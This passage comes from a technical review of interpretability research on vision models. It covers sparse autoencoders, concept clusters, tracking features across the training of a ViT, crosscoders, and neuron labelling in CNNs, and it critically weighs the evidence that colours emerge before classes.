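The CLS token can hold little information until very late in the network. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on the CLS token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2. In the early layers, the SAEs could reconstruct the token with very few active latents, and linear probes couldn't recover the class. Anybody who studied only this token would miss the colour stage, because the colours are in the patch tokens. In CLIP, Chatzoudis and colleagues found that what an MLP adds to a patch token is mostly explained by features from the same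 layer, while what it adds to the CLS token draws on features from many earlier layers.

Olson and colleagues also compared their latents with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, so that a corgi is a dog and a dog is an animal. For each latent, they found the smallest WordNet group that contained all the ImageNet classes activating it, and calculated what fraction of the group's classes did so. At layer 24, most latents responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. One exception responded to seven species of bird and scored 0.12, because ImageNet has 59. At layer 36, 90 latents responded to every class in a group of two or more, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. (The paper's discussion section says that early layers fit the tree better, but its results point the other way.)

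### Clusters instead of directions

SAEs are based on the assumption that a concept is a direction. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) instead treated any dense group of similar activations as a concept. They took a quarter of ImageNet's training images and picked one small group of neighbouring patches from each, usually near the centre. For every layer of four base-size ViTs (a supervised one, CLIP, DINO and MAE), they compressed the activations of these patches to fewer dimensions and ran a clustering algorithm that leaves out isolated points as noise.

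In layer 6, the clusters mostly captured structures, shapes and parts of objects, and their arrangement did not follow WordNet's categories. By layer 11, clusters from the same category often lay close together. Dogs formed a distinct region in CLIP, DINO and MAE, and the two self-supervised models, DINO and MAE, also grouped human necks, shoulders and legs. The supervised model's clusters were the least organised.

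Vielhaben and colleagues compared whole clusterings with a score called concept-based alignment, which measures how often two clusterings match on whether a pair of patches is grouped together. Suppose layer 6 groups a dog's ear with a cat's ear and a dog's nose with a cat's nose, while layer 11 groups the same four patches by animal. The two layers match on only two of the six possible pairs, because both separate the dog's ear from the cat's nose and the dog's nose from the cat's ear. The alignment is 2/6, or 0.33. The real score also allows for partial membership of clusters.

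The same score can measure how well the clusters match ImageNet's classes. In CLIP, DINO and MAE, this match improved markedly at layer 7, the same layer where the clusters' match with position in the image fell most. In the supervised model, the jump came at layer 10. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that supervised training doesn't reward keeping related classes together, and may even push them apart to avoid confusion.

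The evidence for that explanation is weak, though it is plausible. From layer 8 onwards, the supervised model's activations were much harder to compress, and Vielhaben and colleagues put less trust in those clusters. They also judged the arrangement by eye, using maps that labelled each cluster with the most common category among its images. A cluster of grass patches could be labelled "animal" because cows were standing on the grass. A cluster for a shade of brown could look like a dog cluster if dogs supplied all the brown patches.

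### What the last layer still contains

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the output of a single model, DINOv2. Its SAE describes each token with about 8 active latents out of 32,000 and explains over 88% of the variance. The paper also identified which latents contributed most to the predictions of linear predictors for three tasks.

| Task | Most important concepts |
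|---|---|
| Naming the object | A wide range, including objects, their parts and "Elsewhere" concepts |
| Marking out regions of the image | Borders of objects (all of the top 50) |
| Estimating depth | Perspective lines, shadows, and changes between fine and coarse detail |

An "Elsewhere" concept for rabbits is active on the patches around a rabbit but not on the rabbit itself, and it becomes inactive if the rabbit is masked out. A map of where it is active would misleadingly suggest that the model relies on the background. CLIP-Dissect, which chooses labels from a word list, would probably label it "rabbit", without showing that it is active around the rabbit rather than on it.

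The longer first version of the study, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), describes several other kinds of concept. Hundreds of latents are active only on this DINOv2's four register tokens, which, like the CLS token, belong to no patch. These latents respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. Some latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts, or for vertical and horizontal lines. A few are active across the whole dataset and mark whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Position is encoded in many dimensions in the early layers but only about two by the final layer.

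DINOv2's output therefore encodes more than objects. Colour can also survive to the last layer, at least in models trained on images and text. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained a network to rebuild photographs from the last layer of SigLIP, a variant of CLIP, and of its successor, SigLIP2. They then fitted a single matrix that converts a photograph's features into those of the same photograph with red and blue swapped. When they applied this matrix to every token, the rebuilt photographs had red and blue swapped, so the network could not have been guessing colours only from the objects, for example by painting every tomato red.

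The matrix mixes all 768 coordinates of a token, so the last layer can keep colour information without having any colour neurons. This helps explain why Dorszewski and colleagues found almost no colour neurons in block 12.

### Faults of sparse autoencoders

An SAE's features depend partly on chance. Fel and colleagues point out that ordinary SAEs find different features when retrained. Their version reduces the problem by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Tracking features over time, as Järve and colleagues do, requires making sure that a change comes from the model and not from the SAE. Clustering has a similar problem. In the late layers of most models, two clustering runs by Vielhaben and colleagues had an alignment of only about 0.84. The score is based on pairs, and even quite different clusterings can agree on many of them.

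Latents can also divide up concepts in unhelpful ways, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes three. In feature splitting, several latents share one concept, so that "striped belly" becomes one latent for stripes and another for bellies. In feature composition, concepts that often occur together merge into one latent, as with the watermelon. In feature absorption, a specialised latent takes over some of the cases a general latent should cover, and the general latent stays inactive in those cases.

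Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested SAEs meant to arrange visual concepts from general to specific. Both all-or-nothing and gradual absorption damaged this arrangement. In gradual absorption, the latent for "tennis" weakens as the one for "tennis racket" strengthens.

Absorption could exaggerate the order from colours to classes. In a late layer, an SAE can activate fewer latents by using one for Granny Smiths instead of separate ones for green and apple. If it does the same for broccoli and frogs, the latent for green may disappear even though the layer still represents the colour.

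The size of an SAE's dictionary, meaning its number of latents, also affects how well the latents capture visual properties. Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one property, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. They found the latents that best matched each property in labelled photographs, then checked whether these latents switched on or off when the property changed. Latents from larger dictionaries matched the labels better but often responded worse to the edits, and moderate sizes were the best compromise. Part of the better match is due to chance, because a larger dictionary offers more latents to choose from. Among the measures they tested, only their own two reliably distinguished a trained SAE from one with random weights.

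Fel and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt, about whether concepts are directions at all. Because a block adds up the weighted averages from all its attention heads, they propose that a token is a sum of several mixtures, which might place it near "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. On this view, a concept is a region around a landmark, and a direction only approximates it. They present this as a working hypothesis with preliminary evidence, such as the finding that about ten landmarks per image can rebuild its tokens as well as their SAE can.

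### How far the neuron labels hold up

The broad order holds up well. People labelled the SAE features, so CLIP's associations can't have produced the same progression in those features. The clusters don't depend on directions, and they also progress from shapes and parts to categories. Splitting and absorption can change the share of features in a category, but they are unlikely to make animals' foreheads appear before L-shaped corners.

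The claim that later layers encode more concepts has weaker support. The number of latents is poor evidence, since researchers choose it. It is better to compare layers at the same reconstruction error. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, deeper layers generally needed more latents, or more active ones, to reach the same error, though the last two needed fewer. Vielhaben and colleagues also found more clusters in later layers, but fewer points were counted as noise there, which could account for some of the increase.

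Late layers can also keep information about colours, borders and lighting, spread over many neurons or stored in tokens that a study left out. "Colours first, classes last" therefore describes the order in which concepts become easy to find, but is a poor guide to what the model still represents at each depth.

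## Following sparse features through the training of a vision transformer

Researchers have mostly derived neuron labels, SAE features and clusters of patches from fully trained models. Järve and colleagues instead fitted SAEs to the blocks of a small ViT at many epochs of its training, and tracked the block where each feature was easiest to detect. They found that features moved towards earlier blocks, that the features of the deep blocks settled first, and that features specific to one ImageNet class became much more common as training went on. This is the most direct evidence so far on how a ViT's features develop. But they did not count colour or texture features, and an unusual learning-rate setting may explain part of the movement towards earlier blocks.

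### The training run and its autoencoders

The model is a ViT-Tiny, which has 12 blocks like a base-size ViT but represents each token with 192 numbers instead of 768. It was trained for 300 epochs to classify the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k and reached 72.55% accuracy. A second copy was trained on Mixed 10, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into ten broad ones, and reached 86.37%.

At each sampled epoch and block, Järve and colleagues recorded the CLS token for 100,000 training images and trained an SAE with 960 latents on these activations. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest latents across a batch of images, so an image has 32 active latents on average but a complicated one can have more. They trained more than 1,600 SAEs for the epochs used as starting points for tracking, and the full analysis of the ImageNet model took about 192 hours on one GPU.

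They then ran the 50,000 validation images through the model and the SAEs. This gives every latent an activation profile, which lists its activation on each image. The images are the same at every epoch and block, so they could compare the profiles even when the model's internal coordinates had changed.

### Recognising a feature somewhere else

Latent 17 of one SAE need not correspond to latent 17 of another, so tracking a feature requires a way to recognise it in both. Järve and colleagues used two scores based on Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the images from weakest to strongest activation in each of two profiles and measures how well the rankings agree. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

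The fixed-SAE score reuses the SAE from the feature's starting point. To look for a feature from block 9 at epoch 1 in block 6 at epoch 50, the method feeds the later activations into the original SAE and compares the latent's new profile with its original one. A high score means that the same direction still picks out the same images.

A low score is harder to interpret. Suppose a latent detects green along the direction (0.8, 0.6), and further training rotates the direction for green to (−0.6, 0.8). The two directions are at right angles, so the old latent stops responding to green, even though the model represents green just as well as before.

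The independent-SAE score avoids this problem. It compares the original profile with those of all 960 latents in the SAE trained at the new location, and keeps the best match. In the example, the new SAE could have its own latent along (−0.6, 0.8), which would match well. But this score fails if the new SAE split the feature into several latents or did not learn it at all.

Each score can miss a feature that is present, so the method takes the larger of the two. As a check, Järve and colleagues looked at a feature from block 9 at epoch 1 that responded to tube-like objects. Its best matches at later epochs did too.

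One weakness is that most values in each profile are zero. With 32 of 960 latents active per image, an average latent is inactive on about 48,000 of the 50,000 images, and Spearman's correlation treats all of these as tied. Järve and colleagues acknowledge that ties can distort the score, and suggest comparing only the images that activate each latent most.

### Measuring where a feature is and how far it moves

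Each feature has a grid of scores across blocks and epochs. Järve and colleagues discard scores that are at most half the feature's highest score, not counting its perfect match with itself. They count a feature as emerging at the first of three consecutive sampled checkpoints that each have a remaining score in any block. It disappears when five consecutive checkpoints have none, unless it later returns permanently.

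At each epoch, the blocks that survive get weights proportional to e^score, which add up to one. The layer centre is the weighted average of the block numbers. Drift is the average centre over the last 5% of the feature's active epochs minus the average over the first 5%. A negative drift means the centre moved towards earlier blocks.

The table shows an invented feature with a best score of 0.8 and therefore a threshold of 0.4. For simplicity, it covers one early and one late epoch, and no other blocks pass the threshold.

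| Block | Early score | Early weight | Late score | Late weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0 |

The early centre is 7 × 0.30 + 8 × 0.37 + 9 × 0.33 = 8.03, and the late centre is 5 × 0.32 + 6 × 0.39 + 7 × 0.29 = 5.97. The drift is 5.97 − 8.03 = −2.06, so the feature has moved about two blocks earlier.

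Two further measures describe how concentrated a feature is. Localisation is 1 when a feature survives in a single block and 0 when it has equal weight in all twelve. Three equal blocks give 0.56 and four give 0.44. Stability is the share of a feature's active life, weighted by its strength and localisation, that it spends within one block of its main block. These measures define the following groups:

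| Group | Condition |
|---|---|
| Spread | Average localisation below 0.5 |
| Migrating | Not spread, and a drift of more than one block in either direction |
| Stable | Not spread, a drift of less than half a block, and a stability of at least 0.7 |

Some features belong to none of these groups. Järve and colleagues describe the cut-offs as practical choices rather than natural boundaries.

The centre depends mainly on which blocks pass the threshold, because scores lie between 0 and 1, so e^score only varies between 1 and 2.7. In the example, block 6 has a much better late score than block 7 (0.8 against 0.5) but not a much larger weight. If the threshold were a third of the best score instead of half, four blocks would pass at each epoch, the drift would shrink to −1.3, and the feature would count as spread instead of migrating.

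The threshold is also relative to each feature. If a feature's best match anywhere else is only 0.1, the feature still counts as present wherever it scores above 0.05. Some of the tracked features may therefore be only weak matches.

### Features move towards earlier blocks

Järve and colleagues found that few features moved to deeper blocks. The share that did was no more than about 4% at any starting point, and the highest values came mostly from early checkpoints. Movement towards earlier blocks was more common, especially in the first part of training. The average drift was about 2.5 blocks at the starting points where this movement was strongest.

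Features found at epoch 1 mostly moved from around blocks 4–6 to around blocks 2–4. Features found at epochs 100, 200 or 300 could often be traced back to deeper blocks, and had moved one to three blocks closer to the input by the end of training. The features of a nearly finished model had therefore often been detectable earlier in training, but deeper in the network.

The researchers start from the block where they found a feature, which is not necessarily where it was most detectable at the beginning of training. So even a feature found in block 1 can count as moving earlier if it was at first most detectable in deeper blocks. In the ImageNet model, movement towards earlier blocks was most common among features found in early blocks, while in the Mixed 10 model it was most common among those found in later blocks.

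Features from deep blocks became stable first. Features from early blocks stabilised later and never became as stable. Yet some features that early blocks learned near the start of training lasted through most of it, even as their position shifted. Features that the middle and deep blocks learned equally early tended to disappear sooner. Järve and colleagues link the long lifetimes to residual connections.

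The movement may happen because a deep block is the first to produce a useful feature, and an earlier block then learns to produce it too. The deep block could then build something more complex from it. Järve and colleagues see their results as consistent with a study of ResNet50, a CNN, in which important features became simpler during training.

The SAEs could also produce some of the movement. Järve and colleagues trained each SAE for 150 epochs instead of until it stopped improving, and the reconstruction error was highest in deep blocks late in training. If these SAEs missed more features, they would produce fewer matches, and the layer centres would shift towards earlier blocks even if the model did not change. But the same SAEs also had more latents in use, which gives more chances of a good match and would counteract this shift. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

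Training several SAEs with different random seeds at each location would help settle this. Järve and colleagues agree that stronger claims would need repeated seeds. They also trained the ViT only once.

### More class features, but no count of colours

Järve and colleagues looked at the ImageNet classes of the images that activated each feature to find out what it responds to. A feature counts as class-specific if its activation for one class is more than twice its activation for any other. It counts as a superclass feature if a group of two to ten classes stands out in the same way and all share a parent in WordNet.

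| Epoch | Class-specific | Superclass | Other | Total | Share class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 755 | 825 | 8% |
| 100 | 259 | 22 | 678 | 959 | 27% |
| 200 | 401 | 35 | 872 | 1,308 | 31% |
| 300 | 461 | 42 | 903 | 1,406 | 33% |

The table shows that class-specific features became more common over training and that their share grew fastest before epoch 100. It does not show whether they appeared in deep blocks first, because the totals for the last two epochs exceed the 960 latents in one SAE and so must combine features from more than one block.

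Järve and colleagues relate this to earlier work on CNNs, which suggested that low-level features are learned first. Their own data show that class-specific features come late, but don't show that low-level features come early. The "other" group contains every feature that failed the two tests, whether it responds to green, wheels, outdoor scenes or nothing a person could name, so there could be many colour features at epoch 1 or hardly any.

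Some early class-specific features may be colour features. If photographs of one class are usually a shade of blue that is rare in other classes, a feature for that shade would count as class-specific. The absence of superclass features at epoch 1 is also weak evidence about whether broad or narrow categories appear first, because a group of classes counts as a superclass only if all of them share an immediate parent in WordNet.

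A rise in class-specific features is not very surprising in this model, because supervised training optimises the CLS token for predicting the class, and Järve and colleagues examined only that token. They did not study self-supervised training, where such a rise would be more surprising.

Looking only at the CLS token is a bigger problem for colours, because it could miss the colour stage entirely, as in the early layers of the large DINOv2. Early blocks might also be unstable partly because their CLS tokens contain so little.

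Järve and colleagues also measured label entropy, which is low when a feature responds to few classes and high when it responds to many. In the Mixed 10 model, entropy was highest in the early blocks, as expected if features progress from colours in early blocks to classes in deeper ones. In the ImageNet model, it was highest in the deep blocks. Järve and colleagues suggest this is because 960 latents are too few for each of the 1,000 classes to have its own latent.

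A rough calculation shows that the size and sparsity of the SAE can affect how class-specific a layer appears to be. An average latent is active on at least 1 in 30 images, or about 1,670 validation images. At 50 images per class, these must come from at least 33 classes. In Mixed 10, which has 2,700 test images in ten classes, 1 in 30 is only 90 images, which could all come from one class.

Class-specific, superclass and other types of feature followed similar paths, so the move towards earlier blocks does not seem to be a separate stage that only simple features go through.

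### How the learning rate could produce the same pattern

Most of the blocks in this model learned much more slowly than the last one. Järve and colleagues used layer-wise learning-rate decay with a coefficient of 0.75, so each block's learning rate was 75% of the next block's. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), this method leaves the last layer's learning rate unchanged and makes the first layer's very small.

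The usual code differs slightly, because it also reduces the rate of the last block. In *VA-Count / util /lr_decay.py*, an implementation that follows the code of the image model BEiT, the rate for block b of a 12-block model is

rate of block b = top rate × 0.75^(13 − b)

The learning rate is then 75% of the top rate in block 12, 13% in block 6 and 3% in block 1. If Järve and colleagues used this formula, the last block's learning rate was about 24 times the first's. This difference matters more because they used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each weight's updates so that their size depends mainly on the learning rate. Larger gradients therefore can't make up for a low rate.

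This could produce the main results even if ViTs have no general tendency to learn from the top down. Deep blocks would quickly find useful features and settle. Early blocks would take longer to learn the same features, so features would seem to move towards the early blocks, which would still be changing after the deep blocks had become stable. Mixed 10 used the same settings, so its similar results do not rule this out.

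This is my inference. Järve and colleagues report the setting but do not discuss its effect, although they call for tests with other optimisers. The early blocks could also learn a lot over 300 epochs, because the large batches used for ImageNet raised the top learning rate to 0.008, which left about 0.00025 for block 1.

Järve and colleagues took their training setup from *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022). That paper used decay for fine-tuning, with coefficients of 0.75 and 0.85 for two kinds of pretrained model. Decay makes sense in fine-tuning because the early blocks already contain useful features that large updates could destroy, whereas a model that starts from random weights has no such features.

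Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch with two recipes and reached 74.5% and 75.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.55% for Järve and colleagues. Slow early blocks could be one reason for the gap, but so could other differences, such as batch size.

The learning rate also falls almost to zero in every block by the end of training. Features will move less when the weights hardly change, so the decline in movement is not strong evidence that the model had reached a stable arrangement. The simplest way to test the effect of using different learning rates across blocks would be to train the same model with equal rates in all of them. If the early blocks then settled first, the original results would reflect this setting more than ViTs in general.

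It is also unclear how far the results apply to larger models. Järve and colleagues generalise from ViT-Tiny because Wang and colleagues found that its layers resembled those of base-size ViTs. But that comparison used fully trained models, which can be similar without having learned in the same order.

### Edges and named concepts in other training runs

Results from a much larger ViT give some reason to doubt that deep blocks always settle first. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) followed the 32-block image network of an OpenCLIP model, an open version of CLIP, through its public checkpoints. They looked for neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle, as neurons in the brain's first visual area do.

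They showed the network 720 striped patterns: 36 angles, five stripe widths and four positions of the stripes. For each neuron, they calculated

selectivity = |Σ r(θ) · e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

where r(θ) is the response to stripes at angle θ, shifted so that the weakest response is zero. The 2 is there because stripes look the same after half a turn. A neuron that responds only to one angle scores 1, and one that responds equally to all angles scores 0. A neuron counted as selective if its score was higher than about 95% of the scores obtained after shuffling the angles.

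The early blocks were the most selective, and became so very early in training. The deep blocks gradually lost selectivity over many epochs. Mohan and colleagues also compared the trained network with the same network with random weights, which the study of neuron labels in finished ViTs did not do. By the end of training, the early and middle blocks had more selective neurons than the random network, while the deep blocks had become less selective.

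The two studies can both be right. Mohan and colleagues averaged neurons over the patch tokens and measured a single low-level property, while Järve and colleagues tracked many kinds of features in the CLS token. Edge detectors could mature early in the patch tokens while the information that reaches the CLS token keeps changing. The two studies' models also differed in size, task and training data, so the contrast doesn't show that learning-rate decay caused the earlier result. Still, given the contrast, we can't assume that deep blocks settle first for every kind of feature.

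As with colours, the information can survive the loss of selective neurons. In the finished models that Mohan and colleagues tested, a linear predictor could recover the angle of the stripes almost perfectly from every layer they examined. The angle's effect on the arrangement of the images does change with depth.

Edge detectors can also develop without photographs. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) trained small ViTs on images of simulated retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that sweeps across the retina before birth. Models trained on more of these images developed more robust edge representations in their early layers. The training sets ranged from 10,000 to 160,000 images, and every model trained for 100 epochs, so the models with more images also had more training steps. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect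 of more varied data from that of longer training.

*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a study of named concepts over training. It followed 1,000 concepts in a CLIP model trained from scratch, at five blocks of its ViT and six checkpoints. The concepts came from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have marked and named objects and regions.

For each concept, the method finds the average direction of the activations from images that show it, and fits a cone around that direction, limited to the activations' range of lengths. The cone's width is the largest cosine distance between its axis and any of these activations. In the last block, the average width fell from about 0.61 to 0.28 during training, which corresponds to a drop from about 67 to 44 degrees in the angle between the axis and the farthest activation. In blocks 2 to 8, the cones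 became wider.

The cones may shrink in the last block simply because training moves all the images closer together, rather than because concepts become sharper. This would shrink every cone, even for concepts that the model could not tell apart. Tang and colleagues found that the changes were fairly similar across concepts, which fits this explanation. The cones also separated concepts poorly in a fully trained CLIP model. When half of the test images showed a concept, only about 55% of the images inside its cone showed it, averaged over all layers.

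Tang and colleagues measured changes from epoch 10, because a model with random weights has no meaningful direction for a concept. Their comparison therefore leaves out whatever the model learned earlier. They also did not report colours, textures and objects separately, so their results are not a direct test of the order in which these emerge.

No published study seems to have labelled a ViT's neurons or features by type of concept (colour, texture, object and so on) at successive checkpoints. The checkpoints and the labelling tools exist, so such a study would be fairly easy to do.

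### Comparing checkpoints with a crosscoder

A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one shared set of latents for several models, layers or checkpoints, so researchers don't have to guess which latent in one SAE corresponds to which in another. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders to compare checkpoints of language models.

Each checkpoint c has its own encoder matrix and decoder matrix, but all checkpoints share the list of latents f:

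f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c

loss = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i fᵢ ‖dᵢ^c‖

Here x_c is the activation of checkpoint c for the same input, and dᵢ^c is the direction that latent i adds when reconstructing x_c. The last term is the sparsity penalty. A latent adds less to this penalty if its direction has zero length at a checkpoint where the latent isn't needed.

The lengths of the directions therefore show at which checkpoints a feature is present. To compare two checkpoints, researchers divide the direction's length at the later one by the sum of its lengths at both. If the direction for "striped" has length 0.1 at epoch 1 and 0.9 at epoch 100, the ratio is 0.9, so the feature belongs mostly to the later checkpoint. A ratio of 0.5 means that the feature is equally present at both.

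Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of three language models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. They chose checkpoints where accuracy on grammar tests or the activations had changed sharply. In Pythia, accuracy on the grammar tests rose from about chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

They also wanted to know which features mattered for matching verbs to their subjects. For each checkpoint, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if the latent were set to zero. They then expressed these effects as shares that add up to one. Here are four examples from Pythia, after 1, 4 and 286 billion words and word pieces:

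| Feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for particular words and endings mattered early, and detectors for more general grammatical categories mattered later. Similarly, in the multilingual model BLOOM, features for single languages gradually gave way to features that worked across languages. These shares describe how much each checkpoint relies on a feature for one task, which is not quite the same as when the feature first appeared.

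The same method could compare a ViT at epochs 1, 10 and 100. Researchers would only have to label each latent once, as a colour, texture, object or class, and could then see which checkpoints contained it. If they included several blocks from each checkpoint, they could also check whether latents move between blocks. Patch tokens would suit this better than the CLS token.

Shared latents can also be misleading. Suppose a ViT represents only green at epoch 1 but Granny Smith apples at epoch 100. A single latent for Granny Smiths could help to rebuild both checkpoints' activations, by adding green to the first and the apple to the second. Its lengths at the two checkpoints would suggest that the feature existed from the start, although the early model represented only the colour. A study of whether colours emerge before classes would therefore especially need to check what the latent adds at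 each checkpoint, rather than label it from the final model alone.

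## Following concepts through the training of convolutional networks

CNN studies come closer to following named concepts through training than ViT studies do. They suggest that simple features, such as colours, tend to become available before complex ones, but they do not suggest that object detectors start out as texture detectors. In one CNN, the features that mattered most for its decisions became readable at earlier layers as training went on. This resembles the movement towards earlier blocks that Järve and colleagues found in a ViT, although the two studies measured rather different things.

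### Matching neurons to labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) labelled a neuron with a concept by checking whether it responds to the part of a picture that shows that concept. The concepts came from the Broden collection, which has 1,197 of them, including 11 colours, 47 textures and 584 objects. Most labels mark exact pixels, but textures and scenes are labelled for whole pictures.

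The method takes a neuron's values at all positions, enlarges this map to the size of the picture and marks the places where the value is among the neuron's highest 0.5% across the dataset. It then compares the marked area with the area that each concept covers, using a score called intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one area)

The pixel counts cover all the relevant images. If a neuron marks 10,000 pixels, dogs cover 40,000, and 5,000 pixels are in both areas, the score for "dog" is 5,000 / 45,000 = 0.11. A neuron counts as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

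This rule works against common colours. Suppose brown covers 20% of all pixels. Even if a neuron marks only brown pixels, it marks just 0.5% of the total, so its score can't exceed 0.5 / 20 = 0.025. By the same arithmetic, no neuron can be a detector for a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels. The eleven colours together cover all the pixels, so they average about 9% each, and the most common ones are probably above the limit.

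Descriptions written by people don't have this problem. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, sorted such descriptions by type for AlexNet, an early CNN with five convolutional layers. The shares below include only neurons whose descriptions other raters accepted.

| Type of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
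|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 63% | 36% | 18% | 7% | 6% |
| Textures and materials | 33% | 44% | 27% | 31% | 16% |
| Parts, objects and scenes | 4% | 21% | 55% | 61% | 78% |

The order is the same as in ViTs, and it doesn't depend on CLIP or on the 0.04 threshold.

The training task can change which concepts appear. In AlexNets trained without human labels, the last convolutional layer had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of these networks, trained to colour in grey photographs, had almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that neurons represent the concepts a task requires, but this network received only grey images, so it had no colours to detect.

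Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are worth labelling. They randomly rotated the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which preserves its information but mixes the neurons together, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In this CNN, at least, neurons match concepts much better than random directions do, so it makes sense to follow individual neurons through training.

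### Object detectors without a texture stage

Bau and colleagues then labelled the neurons of the same layer at many points while the network was trained to recognise scenes in Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or just over one epoch. The standard training run lasted about 32 epochs.

The neurons showed no sign of moving from one category of concept to another. In particular, they did not become texture or material detectors before they became object or part detectors.

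*Network Dissection* shows that low-level features are more common in the earlier layers of CNNs. Järve and colleagues cite it for the claim that CNNs learn these features earlier in training, but its training experiment covers only the last convolutional layer, so it doesn't show whether the colour detectors in layer 1 formed before the object detectors in layer 5.

Individual neurons did change what they detected. Zhou and colleagues followed six of them and found that one was already detecting snowy mountains at step 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first epoch. Two others first detected roads, then one switched to cars and the other to aeroplanes. Roads, cars and aeroplanes are all objects, so these neurons switched between concepts in the same category. Perhaps they first learned the large grey surface on which cars and aeroplanes tend to stand.

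A neuron can pass through simpler concepts during retraining. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network to recognise scenes, one neuron that had detected white dogs got the labels "white" and "crystalline" before "waterfall". The method could also miss such a stage in a network trained from scratch. A neuron that responds vaguely to rough surfaces may not score above 0.04 for any of the 47 textures, so it would have no label until it became a good object detector.

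A different kind of experiment also counts against a long texture stage. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, found that a CNN learns most of its information about overall shape in the first few epochs, and that the last few layers hold most of this information. A short texture stage could still fit into those epochs, since AlexNet needed only about one epoch to form its first object detectors.

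### A shared map for neurons from different epochs

Broden has no label for something like "a dark circle on a light background", which a half-trained neuron might well detect. ConceptEvo, a method introduced in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023), doesn't use a fixed list of concepts. It can place neurons from different layers, epochs and models on a shared map, where neurons that respond to similar images are close together.

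The method starts with one fully trained model, such as the CNN VGG19. For each neuron, it finds the ten images that produce the strongest response. It then learns 30 coordinates for each neuron, pulling neurons together if they share top images and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart. A neuron that responds to both dogs and cars ends up between the neurons that respond to dogs and those that respond to cars.

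Next, the method assigns each image a position so that the average position of a neuron's top images is as close as possible to the neuron's position. It can then place any neuron from another epoch or model at the average position of that neuron's own top images.

As a simplified example, suppose that the space has two coordinates and each neuron has two top images. Two photographs of dogs are at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), and a photograph of a car is at (0, 1). If the first dog and the car activate a neuron most at epoch 1, the neuron is halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5). If the two dogs activate it most at epoch 100, it has moved to (0.9, 0.1), between the two dogs.

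To test the map, Park and colleagues showed 260 people sets of six neurons, each represented by nine image patches. Five of the neurons were neighbours on the map and the sixth was chosen at random. Participants picked the neurons that seemed to belong together. Their choices separated the neighbours from the random neuron with an AUC of 0.90 (0.5 is chance) when all the neighbours came from the original model, and 0.86 when they came from different models and epochs.

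These scores support the claim that nearby neurons detect similar things. They don't show which path a typical neuron takes across the map, and for that Park and colleagues mainly offer examples. In the CNN InceptionV3, one neuron responded first to dark backgrounds, then to circles with a dark eye, and finally to heads with a dark eye. This change helped the model to recognise goldfinches. In VGG16, a neuron that had responded to orange circles came to respond to hands, which helped with the class "bow tie". (Over 70% of the bow tie photographs show a person wearing one.)

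Park and colleagues selected these examples by scoring how much a neuron's change matters to a class. For each image of the class, they estimated whether a small step in the direction of the change would raise the class score. The importance score is the share of images for which it would, and it was 0.92 for the change from orange circles to hands. To check these scores, they restored groups of neurons to their earlier activations. Accuracy fell more when they reversed high-importance changes, and sometimes rose when they reversed the least important ones.

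The change from dark backgrounds to heads looks like the progression from simple to complex concepts that Bau and colleagues did not find. The two results are compatible, because Park and colleagues selected neurons whose changes mattered for a class, while Bau and colleagues looked for a general pattern in one layer. Also, every neuron has ten top images, even if it doesn't yet detect anything in particular, so "dark background" may describe what a barely trained neuron happens to respond to rather than a concept the network has learned and will build on.

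### How a high learning rate destroys concepts

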